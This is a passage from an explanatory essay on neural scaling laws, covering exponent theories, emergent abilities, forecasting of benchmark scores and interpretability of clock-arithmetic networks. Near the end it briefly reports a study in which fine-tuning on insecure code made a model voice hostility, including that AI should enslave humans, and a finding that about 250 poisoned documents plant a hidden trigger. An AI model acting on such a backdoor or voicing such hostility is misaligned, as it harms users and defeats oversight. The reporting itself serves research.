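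If a developer makes one pass over the text with a fixed batch size and a similar learning-rate schedule, training time is proportional to D, and the data term falls as D^(−1/3). The fitted Chinchilla exponents for D lie on both sides of 1/3. The original fit gave 0.285 and the refit gave 0.366. The fit with separate width and depth terms gave 0.30, which is more than three standard errors below 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues found 0.41 and 0.51 in two sets of runs on FineWeb-Edu, but they chose the best learning rate for each run, so training time may not have been proportional to D.

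Liu combines the three results into

L = E + A/m + B/ℓ + G/t^(1/3)

where E is the irreducible loss and A, B and G are fitted constants. With the best shape and a single pass over the text, the excess loss falls as N^(−1/3) and D^(−1/3), so N and D should grow at the same rate as the compute budget C increases. The excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6), an exponent of 0.167, close to the 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula.

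Liu also concludes that models need more updates rather than more new text, provided the text is good and varied enough to give accurate gradients. The experiments on repeated text limit this claim, because many passes over the same text could make the model worse.

### Neurons divided among tasks

In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach an exponent of one third in yet another way. They treat neurons, the individual units within a layer, as a resource that a network divides among smaller tasks. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons to square a number, with a penalty that shrank unnecessary weights towards zero. By changing the strength of the penalty relative to the error, they varied how many neurons the network used. The error was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of neurons used.

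When the network had to square two numbers separately, the ratio of neurons used for one task to those used for the other stayed nearly constant as the total number of neurons grew. The error on each task then falls in inverse proportion to the total number of neurons, and so does the combined error. If a language model behaves the same way and its depth grows in proportion to its width, its loss falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters.

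Song and colleagues found that averaging did not cause the improvement on the single task. They also saw no superposition in the two-task experiment, where each active neuron served only one task. Two of the four researchers later worked on the superposition paper, which derived the same exponent from a different mechanism. The resource experiments used only simple mathematical functions, and it is unknown whether tasks in a language model keep constant shares of its neurons.

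### Comparing the explanations

The table lists what each explanation assumes and how researchers could disprove it. Exponents apply to the excess loss unless otherwise noted.

| Explanation | Main assumption | Predicted exponent | Evidence that would count against it | State of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare patterns | The need for skills falls as a power law with exponent a + 1 | a for N, a/(a + 1) for D | A larger exponent for D than for N | Done: the refitted Chinchilla constants contradict the simple version |
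| Data surface | Text lies on a smooth surface of dimension d | Up to 4/d for both N and D | A separate measurement of d that gives the wrong exponent | Done only in small artificial problems |
| Linear models | Fixed features have a power-law spectrum | Set by the spectrum | A measured spectrum that gives the wrong exponent | Not possible directly, because transformers learn their features |
| Longer usable context | Context and correlations follow power laws | 0.12 to 0.20 for D, fitted to the whole loss | A measured exponent outside the predicted range | Done on two small collections: good agreement with little text, weaker with more on one |
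| Superposition | A network stores far more features than it has dimensions | 1 for width | A width exponent that changes with ordinary text | Partly done: open models give 0.91, but width and depth vary together |
| Averaging across layers | Similar layers make independent errors | 1 for depth | A different exponent when only depth changes | Partly done: the Chinchilla fit gives 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Softmax | The correct probabilities are peaked | 1/3 for training time | A different exponent late in training on ordinary text | Partly done: Pythia models agree |
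| Competing tasks | Error is inversely proportional to neurons, and tasks keep constant shares | 1/3 for N | Shares that change as the network grows | Done only for simple functions |

The results on simplified languages are some evidence against the superposition account. Barkeshli and colleagues used the same settings for all four texts, so if the loss followed 1/m on every text, the exponents for N should have been similar. They obtained 0.98 on the simplest text and about 0.5 on the others. But the 1/m law covers only the error from overlapping features, and other errors may matter more in some texts than in others. Neither group measured these errors separately.

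Several explanations can fit the same loss curve, partly because those based on the data usually have an adjustable constant. For example, an exponent of 0.348 for N fits both a = 0.348 in the account based on rare patterns and a surface of 11.5 dimensions. The explanations based on the network have fewer adjustable constants, but several of them give an error of 1/m and then use the same relation between width, depth and N, so the loss curve alone can't show where the 1/m comes from.

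A sum of different power laws can also look like a single one. Suppose the excess loss has two parts, one proportional to X^(−0.25) and the other to X^(−0.45), and they are equal in the middle of the measured range. Over a hundredfold range of X, their sum stays within 3% of a single power law with an exponent of −0.35. If the excess is 0.1 nats, the difference is at most 0.003 nats. The recovered Chinchilla data are precise only to about 0.01 nats, so a single power law would fit such data well even though its exponent matches neither part.

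There is a good case that the scaling laws have no single cause, because each proposed cause is missing from some system whose loss still follows a power law. The random graph has no power law in its data and no obvious smooth surface. The networks trained on it always had two layers, so averaging across more layers can't explain their improvement with N. Song and colleagues found a power law without superposition, and a program that counts transitions produces one without softmax. A mechanism missing from these simple systems could still dominate in a large language model, but the fact that it produces the same curve in another system is not enough to show that it does.

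Researchers also disagree about which kind of cause matters most. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the structure of the data as a leading explanation for the power law, while Liu argues that the exponents depend mainly on the architecture and on broad properties of language such as peaked probabilities. Lavie and colleagues also note that exponents can change with how the model is trained and how the data is prepared, and that the power-law formula may be an artefact of considering too few alternatives when fitting the results.

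Both the data and the training method seem to affect the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on FineWeb-Edu. The exponent for N was 0.35 under the standard rules for setting initial parameters and learning rates, and 0.50 under rules that adjust these settings to the width. The runs also differed in batch size and context length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. A decisive experiment would vary width, depth, training time and text one at a time, with well-tuned settings for every run, and measure which exponents change.

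## From lower loss to abilities on tasks

A developer can use a loss curve to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether the model will add numbers correctly or pass an exam. Very few of the tokens in the average loss relate to any particular ability.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a calculation. A model that gives these tokens a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 nats on them. If a larger model reduces this loss to 0.1 nats, it has more or less learned to calculate, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats. That is about a hundredth of the small gap that the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The average can also fall by much more than that without the model getting better at arithmetic, for instance if it gets better at predicting names and punctuation.

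Any increase in the probability of the true token lowers the loss, but most tests give points only for right answers, and a long answer is right only if all of it is right. A model's loss can therefore fall for a long time while its test score stays the same.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. In their charts, the score stays near chance as training compute grows, then rises well above chance. The table gives the smallest scale at which they considered each ability present. LaMDA is an earlier series of Google models.

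| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
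| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at a larger scale, as it did on the Word in Context test. Neither the largest GPT-3 model nor Chinchilla did better than chance on this test when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause. PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the changes they had proposed.

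These thresholds depend on how developers train and test the models. On 14 tasks in BIG-bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models at least twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text, which contained more code and more languages, may explain this. In the last row of the table, a model with 40 million parameters learned to add eight-digit numbers using written steps, while GPT-3 needed thousands of times as many parameters to add shorter numbers without that training.

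### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They start from the premise that a model's loss on the right answer falls smoothly as the model grows. They illustrate this with a power law, but another smooth curve would do. The probability of the right token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

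Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and that the test accepts it only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^k

The table shows what this does to a ten-token answer.

| Each token right | Loss per token, in nats | Average wrong tokens in ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
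| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As per-token accuracy goes from 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers goes from 11% to 60%.

Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. A model that gets half the tokens right produces a correct ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Researchers also had few large models to test. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and any gradual improvement over the 26-fold gap between the last two would look like a jump.

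The formula explains why a score stays near zero better than it explains why the score then rises steeply. If the loss on the answer falls as a power law in N, a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve towards larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. Going from 10% to 90% correct requires the loss on the answer to fall 22-fold, whatever the answer's length. With an exponent of 0.34, like that of the excess loss on ordinary text, this would take nearly 9,000 times as many parameters. For the whole rise to fit between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the exponent would have to be about 0.95. The loss on a task whose score rises this steeply must therefore fall much faster than the average loss, which the scoring doesn't explain.

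Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, the GPT-3 models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

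Multiple-choice questions require only one answer, so p^k doesn't apply, but the score is still all or nothing. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and divides the rest equally among three wrong ones. It gets the question wrong, but would get it right if the right option rose to 26%. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the four probabilities, would improve only from 0.77 to 0.73. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's Brier scores changed gradually on tasks where its multiple-choice results had jumped.

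They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench involved exact matching or multiple-choice grading. This would be weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks used those two scores anyway. The comparisons that keep a model's outputs fixed and change only the score are better evidence. Chance could also account for some of the claims, because BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and results for about ten model families. That makes nearly 90,000 curves in which a jump could appear.

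Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible, only that some of the reported ones are products of the analysis.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. For six BIG-bench tasks, they measured the loss on the right answers and found that it fell even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

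Later work found tasks on which smoother scores also change abruptly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models at many points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions. They recorded accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right option, and all three began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Researchers therefore can't always extrapolate from a continuous score, because its curve can bend.

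Chance in training can also produce a jump. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models from different random starts and tested them on addition problems longer than those in their training data. The results formed two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

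This matters because developers usually train only one model of each size. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. On a chart, the ability would seem to appear at a threshold, although the larger size only doubled the chance of success.

Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of a model's output, including its vocabulary and average word length, changed abruptly at about the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the loss on single tokens drops in steps. Neither result shows that an ability must appear abruptly as models get larger, since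 a larger model could pass through the same change earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. It leaves open which of the others reflect a change in how the model works internally.

There is also a practical objection to replacing a strict score with a smooth one. Someone who asks a model for a sum needs every digit to be right, and an answer with one wrong digit may be worse than no answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for real mastery of a task, not just about its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on what people want from the model. Partial credit shows developers earlier that an ability is developing, but they still have to forecast the strict score to find out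 when it will be good enough to use.

### The probability on the wrong options

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast than one would expect, given that each answer is a single choice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason, which is that the score depends partly on the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers, while the loss depends only on the probability of the right one.

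For example, suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong option 8%, with most of the remaining probability on words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two options 30% and 35%. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, 1.2 nats instead of 2.3, but it gets the question wrong. Both models have learned which answers are plausible, but the larger one has also learned a misconception.

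A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of both the right option and each wrong one change with scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how these probabilities vary together as compute increases, and suggest that scaling laws for the wrong options may be possible.

### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Some researchers have nevertheless reported simple relations between loss and task scores. In the usual form,

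score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on a chosen test text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a relation of this kind holds. They went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their own models in 2024, and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%.

They sorted the other 28 into five groups. On some tasks the score fell as the loss improved, and on others it changed direction. Some curves were too noisy to extrapolate and some had no visible trend. In the last group, the score rose in an S-shape, so the flat early part gave little indication of the later rise.

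The relation between loss and task performance also depended on the text used to measure the loss. When the researchers measured loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on C4 that had the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 did better. RedPajama includes a lot of code, which probably lowers a model's loss on code without helping it answer questions in a conversation.

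Even the same task could behave differently in two studies. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave a clean curve in one study and a curve that changed direction in another. The two groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other study covered a wider range and found a trend. Lourie and colleagues left another task, SIQA, out of their analysis because the testing software had contained a faulty answer key.

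These examples suggest that the 39% reflects current methods of testing as well as the models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make more tasks predictable. Poor tuning of small models is another likely cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different numbers of training settings for models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they used the best of only four or 16 settings at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law even for the loss, but with 256 settings they found an accurate one. A task curve based on badly tuned small models has the same errors, as well as any errors from the test.

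The paper also cites a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had about the same abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. If that holds generally, loss is a good guide to which of two designs is better when both are trained on the same data. But it still doesn't predict what a model will score at a loss no model has reached before.

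### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. An early example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Wei and colleagues note that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat such falsehoods. A plausible explanation is that next-token training teaches models to predict human text, and a model that does this better will also predict human mistakes better.

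The trend did not hold for every model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. The models and the form of the test were both different, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3 would have improved with more parameters.

A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected further examples, which McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023. In one task, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unusual word given in the instructions. Larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending instead, because they had memorized the saying better.

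Wei and colleagues then tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), they reported that only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, the score fell and then rose again. They suggest that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task that medium-sized models can do, and that only larger models can ignore it and do the real one. OpenAI found a similar reversal with GPT-4 on a task that involves judging whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out.

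A forecast based on the falling part of such a curve would have gotten even the direction of change wrong. The four remaining tasks show that a reversal is not certain.

### When longer training does harm

Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, even when every token is new. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. After tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The additional pretraining had improved the base model, so its loss curve didn't show that it would do worse after tuning.

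Springer and colleagues attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that a change of the same size does more damage to what the model has learned. Fine-tuning is one such change, and storing the parameters with fewer bits is another. The same sensitivity may therefore explain why Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of compression does more harm to models trained on more tokens per parameter.

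The result matters most for small models that developers train far past the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo-1B had been trained on between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens per parameter at the points compared, somewhat more than the smallest Llama 3 model by the end of its training. Harm may begin at a different number of tokens for larger models and for other fine-tuning methods.

### Forecasting a score before training

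The most direct method is to fit a curve relating the score to training compute. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law to the average of the negative logarithm of the success rate. Taking the logarithm undoes much of the distortion that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe, because the logarithm of p^k is k times the logarithm of p.

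OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group, where the forecast was accurate. It said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method uses the logarithm of the small models' success rates, which is undefined at zero, so it can't forecast an ability that none of them has shown.

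A two-step forecast avoids this problem. The first step uses compute, or N and D, to predict the loss on the test's correct answers. The second converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models. Small models that score near chance still contribute to the first step, because their loss on the correct answers is already falling.

Meta used this method for the largest Llama 3 model. It fitted the first curve to small models and the second to both those models and the older Llama 2 models, because the small ones didn't cover the range where accuracy rises. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extended over four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low. Bhagia and colleagues tested the two steps on open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training their small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two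 target models, and the forecasts were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. Other tasks were harder to forecast, particularly those where the score fluctuated from one point in training to the next.

Errors in the two steps can add up. Suppose accuracy rises from 25% to 100% along an S-shaped logistic curve with a steepness of 10 per nat. In the middle of the rise, an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost four percentage points. Near the top of the curve, the same error barely changes it.

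Most researchers can't train their own series of small models, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted curves to dozens of public models. These models' losses can't be compared reliably because the models differ in training text and tokenizer. The researchers instead used scores on standard tests to infer a few underlying abilities, and allowed the rate at which those abilities improve with compute to differ between model families. They could then predict performance on harder tasks from the inferred abilities. This method takes little compute, but it works only if test scores are related to each other in new models as they were in older ones. A developer who trains a model specifically for one kind of task could change those relations.

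### Forecasts that use the start of a training run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of using fixed formulas. Its training data came from 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 collections of text. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 curves of accuracy over time.

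The network uses the model's accuracy during the first 20% of its training run, and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 tokens of test text, to predict the model's accuracy over the rest of the run. Hu and colleagues compared the network with logistic curves that predict accuracy from average loss, with a separate curve fitted for each task. They gave the curves the true loss at each later point, so any error in the curves' predictions came from converting loss into accuracy.

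The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves. The table shows the errors on four tasks, alongside the errors from always predicting each task's average score in the training data.

| Task | Always predicting the average | Logistic curve from loss | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
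| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, knowing a model's exact loss hardly helped to predict its score. The logistic curves did worst on models unlike those they were fitted to. Their errors on the Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with an older type of layer, were about four times as large as on new runs of the kinds of models used in the fit.

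The token probabilities helped, as Hu and colleagues had expected, but a version of the network that used only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves. Adding the average loss to the past accuracies did not help.

The network also estimates its uncertainty. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. When predicting which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task, the network was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves and 50% for a coin toss.

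This is an easier problem than the one OpenAI and Meta faced, because the network uses data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting. It can therefore help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. The tests covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, not writing or programming, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters.

OLMo-Hybrid-7B is a 2026 model, so it is a useful test of whether such forecasts also work for newer designs. But Hu and colleagues made the forecast from published checkpoints, after the model had finished training. A similar test for the leading commercial models of 2026 would require their developers to record forecasts before training and publish them with the results, including the forecasts that failed. They would also have to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers, which a curve from pretraining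 loss to accuracy leaves out.

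## Why knowing the architecture does not explain the behaviour

Developers who can't forecast a model's test score from its loss usually can't work it out from the model's design either. Engineers wrote the program that trains the network and can read every number in the trained network, but they learn what a new model can do mostly by trying it.

### Four things to understand

People who say that they understand a language model, or that nobody does, may be talking about different things.

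| | What it is | How people come to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The operations that turn tokens into probabilities | Its designers specify it |
| Training rule | The loss, the method of updating the parameters, and settings such as the learning rate | Its designers specify it |
| Learned computation | What the trained parameters make those operations do, such as carrying a digit | Researchers work it out afterwards, if they can |
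| Behaviour | The output on inputs that nobody has tried | Researchers test a sample and generalise |

We know from the architecture that attention moves information between positions in a text, but not which information it moves. That depends on the parameters, and training the same transformer design on recipes produces different parameters than training it on computer code.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the study of training to physics, the study of learned mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex, even though researchers can record every parameter, gradient and loss.

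### The argument from design

The belief that people must understand what they have built can be written as an argument.

1. The designers know the architecture and the training rule completely.
2. The architecture, the training rule, the training text and the random starting values together determine the parameters.
3. The parameters determine the model's probabilities for every input.
4. Therefore the designers understand how the model behaves.

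The first three statements are true, or nearly so. (Two identical training runs can end slightly differently, because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order.) But the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but someone can know the rules perfectly without knowing whether White can.

A programmer usually writes the steps that produce a program's answer, whereas the designers of a language model write a training procedure that searches for the model's parameters. Nobody chose any of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameter values, and the only known way to get them is to carry out the training.

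Running the trained model gives its output for one input at a time. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. To understand the behaviour, people need a description that is much shorter than the list of parameters and still predicts what the model will do on inputs they haven't tried. Researchers have found such descriptions for a few very small networks.

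### Addition on a clock face

The best-known case is a network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock, starting again from zero when the sum reaches a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 200,000 parameters to do this on a 113-hour clock. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and they trained it on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

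They then worked out how the trained network gets its answers.

The network's vocabulary table turns each number a into the cosine and sine of the angle w × a, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is a multiple of 1/113 of a full turn.

**Adding the angles.** The attention and feed-forward steps combine the coordinates of the two numbers according to a school formula,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

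and a similar one for the sine.

The last step gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from nearby ones. If neighbouring numbers are 1/113 of a turn apart, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network used five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

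Nobody had programmed any of this. The designers had specified a transformer and a training rule, and neither mentions circles or cosines.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowered the loss on the test questions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead improved its accuracy slightly.

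In the same experiment, a method for adding developed in the network over thousands of updates while hardly showing in its test accuracy. The network soon got all its training questions right by memorising them, but it still failed on most of the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes over the data. Researchers call this delayed rise grokking. The circles had been forming gradually before then, and the sudden rise came as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

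### Other ways to add

Even with this knowledge, a designer could not assume that another small transformer trained on the same task would work in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do arithmetic on a 59-hour clock, varying the width and the strength of attention. Many of the networks reached perfect accuracy by what seemed to be a different method.

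They call the method of adding angles the Clock and the other one the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The Clock method has to multiply coordinates, whereas the Pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which a feed-forward step computes easily.

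The Pizza method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. It makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91%. A Clock network that had given identical answers before the restriction still got all of them right with three circles.

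Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not decode.

Later work disputes even the distinction between the two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had released. In both networks, the numbers entering the feed-forward neurons formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Their proof assumes certain symmetries in the trained neurons, which they checked in many networks.

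McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as versions of one general algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 meets both conditions. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and networks with one to four layers followed this pattern.

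The disagreement is partly about how much detail an explanation needs. Two programs can follow the same plan but differ in their individual steps. The plan explains why a network needs several frequencies, but it doesn't predict which sums the network will get wrong after losing some of its circles. Researchers also can't identify the steps just from how well a formula fits the output. In a Pizza network restricted to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%.

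According to McCracken and colleagues, one team claimed that the Clock method extended to a whole class of mathematical operations, including rearrangements of lists. Another team trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. These networks are hundreds of thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla and perform one exactly defined task, yet after several years researchers still disagree about how they do it.

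### What parameters, data, compute and loss leave open

The quantities in the scaling laws contain even less information than the architecture does. An example with two parameters shows why they can't determine behaviour. Let a model predict y from x by the formula

y = u × x + v × x²

and train it on a single example, x = 1 and y = 2. Any values of u and v that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. At x = 1, the error depends equally on both parameters, so each update changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays as it was at the start.

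| Starting values of u and v | Values after training | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 12 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 | 6 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 18 |

All three models have the same number of parameters, the same data and the same compute. Their losses are equal at every step of training, because the sum of u and v is the same in all three. They still give different answers to a question outside the training data, and only the starting values explain the difference.

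For linear models like this one, theory predicts which solution training will find. Lavie and colleagues explain that gradient descent starting from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, which here is u = v = 1. They call the idea that training also favours simple solutions in deep networks a hypothesis. The existing proofs can't fully explain why training works, because it often works well even where their conditions don't hold.

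A large language model isn't in quite the same position, because it can't fit all its training text perfectly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on the same data to the same loss get about the same test scores. But such models can still fail on different questions, and the previous section gave cases in which the random start or the choice of training text changed what a model could do.

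Small changes in the data can also have effects that nobody would predict from the amount of data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

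The researchers repeated the training with the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile in general. The two fine-tuned models had the same architecture and number of parameters, and had learned to produce the same code. The difference came from what the surrounding text implied about why someone would write such code. No quantity in a scaling law measures this. Even with the original requests, most answers to the selected questions remained harmless, and the effect varied between models.

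Small amounts of data can also have a large effect during pretraining. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's parameters and internal results to work out what computation it has learned. Researchers look for features, which are patterns the network represents, and circuits, which are groups of operations that combine features. This is much harder in large models than in the clock networks, partly because of superposition.

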